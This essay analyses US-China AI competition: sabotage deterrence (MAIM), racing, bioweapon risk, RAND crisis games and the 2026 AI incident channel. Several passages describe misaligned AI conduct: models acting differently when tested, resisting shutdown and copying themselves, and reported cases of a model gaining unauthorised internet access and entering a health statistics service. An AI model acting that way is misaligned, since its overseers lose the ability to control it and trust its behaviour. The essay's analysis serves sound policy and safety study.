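A government that fears domination more will attack a rival's AGI project on weaker evidence. Suppose it rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm it would suffer from attempting sabotage, including any retaliation, at 5, and expects sabotage to work half the time. Sabotage then reduces the expected harm once the chance that the rival is about to succeed exceeds 10%. If the estimate is right, nine out of ten attacks at that threshold will hit a project that was not about to succeed.

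Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most dangerous kind of project would be hard to hide. They call it an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research without human help. It would need enormous data centres, and they say that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, according to most forecasts. Intelligence agencies would also be watching, since spying on a rival's technology is their job.

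This answer is fair if progress takes that long and stays concentrated in a few big buildings. MIRI thinks it might take much less time, and points out that foreign spies would have to judge something developers themselves find hard to predict. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, when developers refine it or give it better tools.

More openness would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. The state could instead threaten something easier to see, such as a rival's ordinary data centres, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

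### Where to draw the line

Research is automated gradually, without the unmistakable sign that a nuclear attack gives. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem", because the leader can advance in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. The record so far supports them. OpenAI's agents already put in more workdays than its researchers, but the researchers still set the priorities. It is hard to say what ratio of agent to human workdays, or what degree of human involvement, should have led Beijing to consider the research fully automated.

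Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the power grid to test that threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but would probably be bolder if it were sure nothing would.

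These examples involve plainly hostile acts that a state can avoid, whereas training better AI models is a normal part of a large industry. A company that wanted to stay well below an unknown limit would have to give up much of its business, and its government would probably not ask it to. Vague limits may therefore deter an obvious crash programme but not gradual progress that could lead to the same result.

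MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A line there would be easier to monitor and would leave more time to respond. It would also prevent a lot of useful AI and change MAIM's purpose from managing the race to stopping it.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one after an attack. Malware that destroys chips would have to spread through different kinds of equipment before anyone switched off the power, and missiles would have to hit many sites. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects slowed down, but none of the attacks, including physical strikes, stopped AI development.

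A delay can still help a rival that is catching up. At the latest rate of progress measured by METR, American models, which lead by an average of seven months, can finish tasks nearly four times as long as the follower's can. Sabotage that held American companies up for six months would reduce this to about 1.2 times. But if both sides were delayed equally, the gap in time would stay the same. A country like Russia, which has little AI of its own, would only postpone the result of the race by sabotaging others.

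It is even less clear that the threat of sabotage would discourage a state from starting an AGI programme. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way, so it may as well try to build AGI.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and its rivals have an 80% chance of wrecking the project. If the state gives up, it gets nothing. If it tries, it has a 20% chance of gaining 100, so giving up is better only if a successful attack would do more than 25 in damage beyond the loss of superintelligence. Destroying the chips might do that much damage. If not, the rivals have to threaten something beyond the AI project to deter the state, which makes a wider war more likely.

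The required penalty is smaller if a state also gains something by stopping. If both sides would stop, and the resulting balance was worth 10 to each, a penalty of 12.5 would be enough. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence can lead to cooperation, because the threat makes a joint limit look better than a race. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to deter. A threatened state has to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it ignores repeated warnings, its rivals learn what it intends.

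### Threats against a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out such an attack on the United States. They note that in 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American domination, which is uncertain and some years away, than risk a nuclear war now.

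Whether Chinese leaders would strike the American programme would depend heavily on how sure they were that the United States would otherwise dominate China. Suppose a strike has an even chance of preventing American domination and a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. If they were certain of domination without a strike, striking would make sense to them if they thought domination was more than a fifth as bad as nuclear war. If they put the chance of domination at 30%, it would have to be more than two-thirds as bad.

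American officials also have to believe the threat. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so officials might take the next one for a bluff. Attacking data centres is also far outside what states now consider acceptable, whereas they treat training AI as normal.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once governments understand the stakes. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that an attacker does not have to go straight from threats to missile strikes, because a few successful cyberattacks would show that it was serious at much lower risk.

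Threats to take the lower steps of escalation, such as covert sabotage, are probably credible because sabotage is cheap and deniable, but it is also the kind of attack most likely to cause only a short delay. A nuclear-armed state is most likely to retaliate against attacks that could set its programme back by years, and it is doubtful whether AGI could take away its ability to retaliate.

Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor information might attack too early, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance better than the attempt to stop it. In their view, critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that agreed steps and better information would reduce those dangers.

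They have a point, since governments could consider sabotage even if nobody had written about MAIM. But the proposal encourages governments to develop ways to cripple each other's data centres and plan how to use them. In a crisis, each side would know that the other had such plans and might want to use its own first. MIRI also asks why, if MAIM described the world as it was, states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI, beyond export controls. Sabotage might stay secret, but then it does not deter anyone who mistakes it for a technical fault.

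Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three will happen. If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, 15%. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that MAIM is unlikely yet probable enough to take seriously.

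### Three ways to avert an attack

A government that wants to protect its AI programme can make an attack less likely to succeed, increase what a rival would lose by attacking, or give the rival less reason to attack. Mueller's chapter examines what each approach would involve.

The first strategy is *denial*, which includes air defences, hidden sites, tougher buildings, better computer security and spare capacity elsewhere. These measures work even if the attacker doesn't believe the defender's threats. But the owner must pay for them in advance, and some slow research down. An attacker will also look for the weakest point, so protecting half the system may achieve little. Denial is least effective against cheap attacks. If a cyberattack costs almost nothing and could prevent a disaster, a rival may try it even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

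Denial can also mean destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them. Mueller includes this option for completeness and warns that it could start a major war between the United States and China.

*Punishment* deters attacks by threatening retaliation. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably already deter a large missile attack on either country's AI industry. Smaller attacks are harder to deter because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a damaged cooling system, and a state cannot retaliate if it does not know who did the damage. A state can make its threat more believable by announcing exactly which attacks will bring retaliation, but its rival then learns how far it can safely go.

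Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough to deter sabotage either. If each side wrecks the other's AI programme, the one that was behind loses less. A state about to lose the race might welcome that outcome, so to deter it, its rival would have to threaten something it valued more than its own AI programme.

*Reassurance* is meant to make peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war partly because they thought their position would only get worse. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI might feel the same way. The United States could offer them joint research, a share of the benefits or a closer look at what its companies are doing. The commitment problem applies here too, since a state can withdraw such offers once it is stronger. Mueller therefore favours benefits that continue as long as both sides behave well, rather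 than a single large concession.

A leading state can reassure a nervous rival simply by not overselling the military potential of AGI, as Mueller advises. The US government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising that their technology will transform the world.

The three strategies partly conflict. A state cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and the forces it needs for retaliation may look like preparations for an attack. Some measures avoid this conflict. Identifying cyberattackers more reliably strengthens punishment without threatening anyone, and spare data centres protect a country without giving it new weapons.

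Several RAND researchers would base a whole policy on such measures. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against new weapons a rival might develop with AI.

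They therefore disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether data centres should be hard to destroy. A frightened rival may be tempted to attack easy targets, but it may also be willing to wait because it knows it can still stop the programme later. Protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to work, but a rival that sees the protection going up may decide to strike before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja see a similar danger in better computer security, because a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might go to war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. Protection is therefore safest if it comes early, while most governments still regard data centres as ordinary commercial buildings.

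## Dangers that all rivals share: loss of control and wider access to weapons

A state that protects its AI programme from sabotage and wins the race could still lose control of the system it built, or the technology could reach people who want to kill on a large scale. Either would endanger other states as well as the winner.

### How an AI system could end up with the wrong goals

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals other than the ones people meant to give it. Developers cannot write those goals directly into a model, so they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a stand-in for what they want. A customer-service model that earns a reward for every day without complaints might learn to solve customers' problems or to make complaining difficult.

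Training can also produce good behaviour for the wrong reasons. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour, and that developers reward what a model does while knowing little about why it does it. Similarly, an employee who is honest on principle and one who is honest only when watched behave the same while the boss is present. Leading models can now often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes act differently as a result, so good test results are weaker evidence than they used to be.

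A misaligned system could be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants living where engineers, who have nothing against ants, want to build a reservoir. Many researchers expect capable systems to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. A superintelligence could copy itself to other computers or talk people into leaving it running, so people would probably have to stop it before it became that capable.

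Nobody knows how likely humans are to lose control of AI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but a system could seek power and fail to get it. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

### Why haste makes the problem harder to catch

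In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and tests show how close the AI is to it. If the AI is about to pass it, the developer has to be able to stop, so a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping.

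A race also leaves less time to study each model. Suppose a company replaces its best model every six months, and a thorough search for hidden goals takes four months. If competition doubles the pace, the next model arrives after three months, before the search is finished.

Those who favour speed point out that slowing AI down also slows safety research, because researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones and can use them as assistants. In the example, an assistant that cut the search from four months to two would solve the problem. But the assistant would help only if someone assigned it to that work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to draw most human and AI labour into making models more capable.

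They also stress that alignment would remove only one of several dangers. People could use an obedient AGI to seize power, and a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid change could overwhelm one institution after another until society broke down, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer controlled the outcome. If each of these four dangers and misalignment had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 11%. Laws and international agreements could help with the other four dangers, but they take years to negotiate, and faster AI research does little to speed up the negotiations.

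### OpenAI's halt in training and the resignations of 2026

From 20 September until 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. In August, according to Axios, the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning.

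The September halt is evidence that a company can stop in the middle of a race. It is less reassuring about whether companies can prevent such incidents, because OpenAI stopped only after the model had gained access it was not supposed to have. The incident was still far from a loss of control in Carlsmith's or Hawking's sense, since the company was able to shut the work down.

That same month, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Both statements appear in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and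 called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

These people have seen more than outsiders, but their statements are judgements, not measurements. Colleagues who know the same facts have stayed, perhaps because they disagree, think they can do more good inside, or are well paid. The resignations might even make the companies less careful if the most worried employees are the ones who leave. Nevertheless, on 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

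### The Manhattan Trap

Some people accept that superintelligence is dangerous and conclude that their own country must build it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to defeat this position on its own terms. They grant the two assumptions that make racing attractive and ask what else follows from them:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. If it would not, coming second would be tolerable.
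2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first. If they did not, the rival would have no reason to race.
3. A rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project succeeded.
4. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be catastrophic.
5. The system would have to improve extremely fast to get decisively ahead of every other country's AI. Such speed would leave very little time to work out how to control it.
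6. The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. A race to protect democracy could therefore end it.

The winner of the race would have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own political system. Katzke and Futerman claim that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should also expect a higher risk of losing control. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

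The leading state could escape the danger of attack if its rival did not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but such a rival would not be racing. It could also escape if the rival did not know how far the project had got, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. A rival that expected to win would have no reason to attack, but it would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time for caution. Espionage would let the rival keep up with little effort, but preventing it would give the rival more reason to attack.

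The strongest part of the case is the argument about speed. Slow progress would give rivals time to copy the leader or interfere, so the lead would probably not be decisive, while fast progress would make AGI harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state has a decisive advantage only while it controls the system that provides it. The risk of losing control therefore makes the advantage less valuable as well as more dangerous to pursue.

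Katzke and Futerman argue less convincingly that an AI powerful enough to give a state a decisive military advantage could also escape human control. They assume that such an advantage would require agents that pursue goals on their own, which is plausible for superintelligence but not for every weapon that AI might help to invent. For example, a system that located every enemy submarine could upset the nuclear balance without being able to plan or act for itself. Nuclear deterrence may also make an open attack less likely than they suggest.

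The argument is also limited to crash programmes for superintelligence. It does not apply to a country that wants better software, richer companies and a somewhat stronger army, and most of what the United States and China are visibly doing serves those aims. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological lead without a crash programme.

### Whether stopping would hand the future to a less careful rival

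The usual reply is that someone will build the technology anyway. If the more careful country stops, the less careful one will win, and the world will face the same risk of losing control with worse people in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this argument as part of his case for a healthy American lead.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a state might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build it, and American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it instead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. If they consider these two outcomes equally bad, they will build it, even though doing so risks everyone's survival.

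The result changes if they consider domination much less bad than extinction. Suppose losing control counts as a loss of 100, Chinese domination counts as a loss of 20, and a Chinese system would escape control 30% of the time. Building then has an expected loss of 10 and holding back has an expected loss of 8.8, so holding back is slightly better. With the original scores, holding back is also better if American restraint reduces the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to less than 10%.

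The reply therefore depends heavily on whether restraint would influence the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that no government is in that situation, because racing makes the rival more likely to race. China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence now, which supports their argument, but it could start.

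The reply also assumes that one's own side is the careful one. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work, since the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. In China, *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival is only an essay, which is weak evidence of how Chinese companies test their models.

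The longer a pause lasts, the more ground rivals can gain. OpenAI's halt lasted 11 days, about 5% of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. A halt that short would hardly give China the lead. OpenAI ran a bigger risk of falling behind Anthropic and Google, whose best models are roughly level with its own. The argument that pausing lets a rival win is much stronger against a long halt by one country alone, especially if the rival is close behind and has enough chips to overtake it.

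### Weapons in the hands of small groups

James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, but in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues he predicts that the most worrying effects on security will come from individuals, terrorist groups and groups with unclear ties to governments. AGI could help them make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. He worries slightly less about states, because they fear retaliation and cannot easily keep a disease they release from infecting their own people. He also expects laboratory accidents to become more likely.

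Fearon considers it obvious that if everyone could make a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. If one person in 100 million tried, and each of those 80 people had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 8%. If AI raised each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance would rise to 55%. Deterrence does little against such people, since many would not care about retaliation and the authorities might never identify them.

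The evidence of a near-term danger is stronger for cyberattacks, the subject of the companies' open letter in August, than for biology. A hacking agent can do its damage entirely through computers, whereas a biological weapon still takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Miles Brundage predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and would dramatically lower the barriers to both cyber warfare and biological weapons. The prediction about biology is harder to check, because researchers can test how well a model answers questions about biology but cannot let amateurs make a real weapon to see whether the advice is enough.

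AI could also help defenders by speeding up the design of vaccines and treatments. But a contagious disease can keep spreading while people test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. A lead in AI would not protect a country from an epidemic that began elsewhere.

Fearon's other concern is subversion. Small groups could use AI to run more effective influence campaigns, which would make people trust each other and their governments less. A divided society might then be unable to agree on how to deal with any problem, including AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Even so, Fearon thinks it fanciful that anyone could use AI to control what a large majority believes. Competing campaigns seem more likely to leave people doubting everything.

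Fearon sees a common interest between the United States and China in keeping such weapons from terrorists, though the civilian uses of AI will make this extremely difficult. He expects less cooperation on propaganda, which governments themselves produce. His ranking of the dangers has a large gap because he says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own. He also doubts that it is useful to try to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare still turned out to be a real danger.

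### How stolen and published models spread

When people use a model on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. The developer can't do these things to anyone who has their own copy of the weights. That person can also train the model further until it no longer refuses.

Theft by spies is one way a model's weights can get out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which protects against the most determined operations by well-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. The companies may have improved since then. AI can help them find weaknesses in their own security, but it can also help thieves.

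Very strict security has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman note that isolating computers from outside networks and keeping staff under close surveillance could drive away talented researchers. Putting everything in a few guarded sites would also make the project easier to destroy. Strict security can also fail, as it did when secrets from the Manhattan Project reached the Soviet Union.

A government that stole a model would probably try to keep it from terrorists, but it might guard its copy less well than the original owner did. A small group that obtained the weights would lack the chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, but it might need only a few to plan one attack. A lack of chips therefore limits thieves much more in economic or military competition than in terrorism.

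Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so nobody has to steal them. If Chinese models stay about as far behind American ones as they are now, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American system could be free to download within a year, and nobody could recall the copies. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem in the development of superintelligence, which they call the "unilateralist's curse". When many developers judge a risk separately, the least cautious one decides the outcome for all.

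Open models also have benefits that make a general ban hard to justify. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and independent researchers can examine it for flaws. The case for withholding weights is strongest for models that would give an amateur substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction. But better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous systems on widely available hardware, so restrictions mainly provide time to prepare defences.

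### How an AI incident could look like an attack

RAND has run hundreds of simulations of crises that advanced AI might cause, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Rich Girven, one of the researchers involved, says the aim is to prepare for such crises, not to predict them. The exercises resemble a meeting of the US president's senior security advisers. Participants receive a briefing, discuss what to recommend, and then learn that the situation has changed.

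*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 total participants, 17 were current or former US officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts.

When the game starts, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are spreading through computers around the world and have begun to take over factories.

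Participants recommended completely different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses, even though they did not yet know who the attacker was.

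Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. But participants doubted that the government could shut down selected machines across the country, or even knew which ones were most at risk. They wanted backup systems for essential services and a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from the companies. In all four runs they also wanted a back channel to Beijing that existed before the crisis.

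US officials could easily mistake an AI incident for a Chinese attack. Suppose a major Chinese cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and an AI incident that looks the same has a 3% chance. If such an event occurs, the chance that China is responsible is only 25%, but officials who had never considered a rogue AI might be almost certain it was China. If the incident hit both countries, Chinese officials would face the same uncertainty about the United States. A government could also exploit the confusion by disguising a deliberate attack as an accident.

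RAND also ran ten exercises, with 119 participants, on a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). A government that saw only the first cases might suspect a weapon.

These exercises are better evidence of what would confuse officials than of how likely such crises are. RAND's researchers chose the culprit in Robot Insurgency, and the participants all played advisers to the American president, so the results cannot show how Beijing would respond. The scenario may also make attribution too easy, because the players eventually get a clear answer. In a real crisis, investigators might recognise an American model and still not know whether it had acted alone or whether a foreign government or criminal group had stolen it and given it orders.

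## Talks, crisis channels and declarations between governments

Officials in RAND's exercises could not tell a rogue AI from a Chinese attack, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing to be in place before a crisis. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create one. It could let a government quickly explain an accident before its rival decides it was an attack, but it does not limit either side's AI.

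A guilty government can also send a reassuring message, so the value of a message depends on how hard it is to fake. In the earlier example, officials facing a huge cyberattack should put the chance that China launched it at 25%, and the chance that it was an AI accident at 75%. Suppose every such accident starts with a Chinese model, and Beijing would send a prompt warning in 80% of accidents. If Beijing would also falsely report an accident in 40% of deliberate attacks, a warning should lower the probability officials assign to an attack to about 14%. If the warning must include details that investigators can check, such as which model escaped and how to recognise its traffic, Beijing might manage to fake a convincing one in only 5% of attacks, and the probability would fall to about 2%.

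Silence is also informative. With the first set of numbers, it raises the chance of an attack from 25% to 50%. A channel that one side relies on and the other neglects could therefore make a crisis worse.

A declaration works by setting an expectation. Once a government has publicly promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, its rivals and allies can criticize it for breaking the promise, and its own officials can cite the promise when someone proposes automating a step in the launch process. Declarations work much better for conduct that others can see than for software inside a command bunker.

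### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his messages by telegraph. He later recalled, in remarks quoted by Lawfare, that the embassy could only pray that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office and not stop to chat with a girl. The crisis left leaders on both sides wanting better ways to handle the next one (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). In June 1963 they agreed on a direct link, which carried typed text rather than the red telephone calls shown in films.

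The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Six-Day War, four years after it was set up. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Governments would use an AI incident channel in much the same way.

Operators tested the hotline every hour, so each side knew someone would be at the other end. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in writing which events called for a message, including an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and signs of interference with warning systems. Neither the hotline nor the agreement slowed the arms race, and the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold in the 25 years after the hotline opened.

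China has been a less willing partner. Washington and Beijing have negotiated several crisis links since the Clinton years, but Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

*Call Me Maybe*, a study of hotlines for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, finds their effectiveness highly uncertain but still considers them valuable, because a war with weapons of mass destruction could kill so many people that even a small chance of stopping one matters. It also warns that existing hotlines might fail in the conflicts they are meant to control, for instance under cyberattack. A hotline for AI crises would be especially vulnerable, because an AI spreading through computer networks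 might disable the link or forge messages on it. The two governments would therefore need equipment that the AI could not reach.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have announced or described three understandings on AI since 2024. They gave matching accounts of the first but not of the latest.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
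| September 2026, Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next meeting "by November 2026"; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", next meeting "in November 2026"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | No major military operation starts without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the Lima statement six months after their officials held a single round of AI talks in Geneva. The subject then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start AI talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

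Each side could present the talks at home as proof of its own strength. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the two sides would be talking if China were ahead, and spoke of rolling out American practices and values "to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, similarly called the result of the whole Beijing summit a "mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

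Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counts this as the first AI dialogue and places it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement helps because both men have direct access to their presidents. But neither runs the armed forces or spy agencies that would have to interpret a sudden cyberattack, and a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the work on AI.

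The agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese government's statement still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference matters because the governments have not defined an "incident". An official who takes "super intelligence" in the researchers' sense could argue that the channel covers only systems far beyond today's. The two presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), which may matter just as much if an AI accident looks like an act of war.

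On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

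### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on renting chips took effect. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved. An air-defence battery that fires on its own would violate the first version but probably not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it clearly covers an officer who approves each shot but might also cover one who only switched the system on that morning.

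The Chinese account is more general. In the state news agency Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump lists "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The report does not mention military operations, and neither government appears to have published a text.

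Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's account, but also with a much weaker understanding. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer because both governments published the same commitment. Holding China to the Shenzhen understanding would require citing an American official's television interview.

### What is still missing

Bessent expects each side to alert the other quickly to a serious incident. EconoTimes notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

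A recent case shows how hard it would be to set the threshold for reporting incidents. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington might have considered the event too minor to report, while Beijing might have seen an American AI breaking into a government computer. A low threshold would catch such cases but could produce so many alerts that nobody would read them carefully.

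The American government would also depend on companies to tell it what had happened. A company may need days to work out what its model did, and it has commercial and legal reasons to say little until then. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du (2026) observe in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* that reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but the party that reports it bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. Rival governments presumably have an even stronger incentive to stay silent with each other.

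The dialogue includes no commitment to slow the development of AI, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The governments also haven't announced any way to check each other's conduct. In the earlier game with a 5% risk of catastrophe, pausing made sense for a state only if it was at least 93% sure that its rival would pause too. Talks alone are unlikely to create that much confidence.

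It is doubtful whether the session planned for November took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November. A week later, Gilad Abiri wrote in a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin that the session was still due that month, and there seems to have been no public report of it since. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, so officials may count that meeting as the planned session, or they may have met without announcing it.

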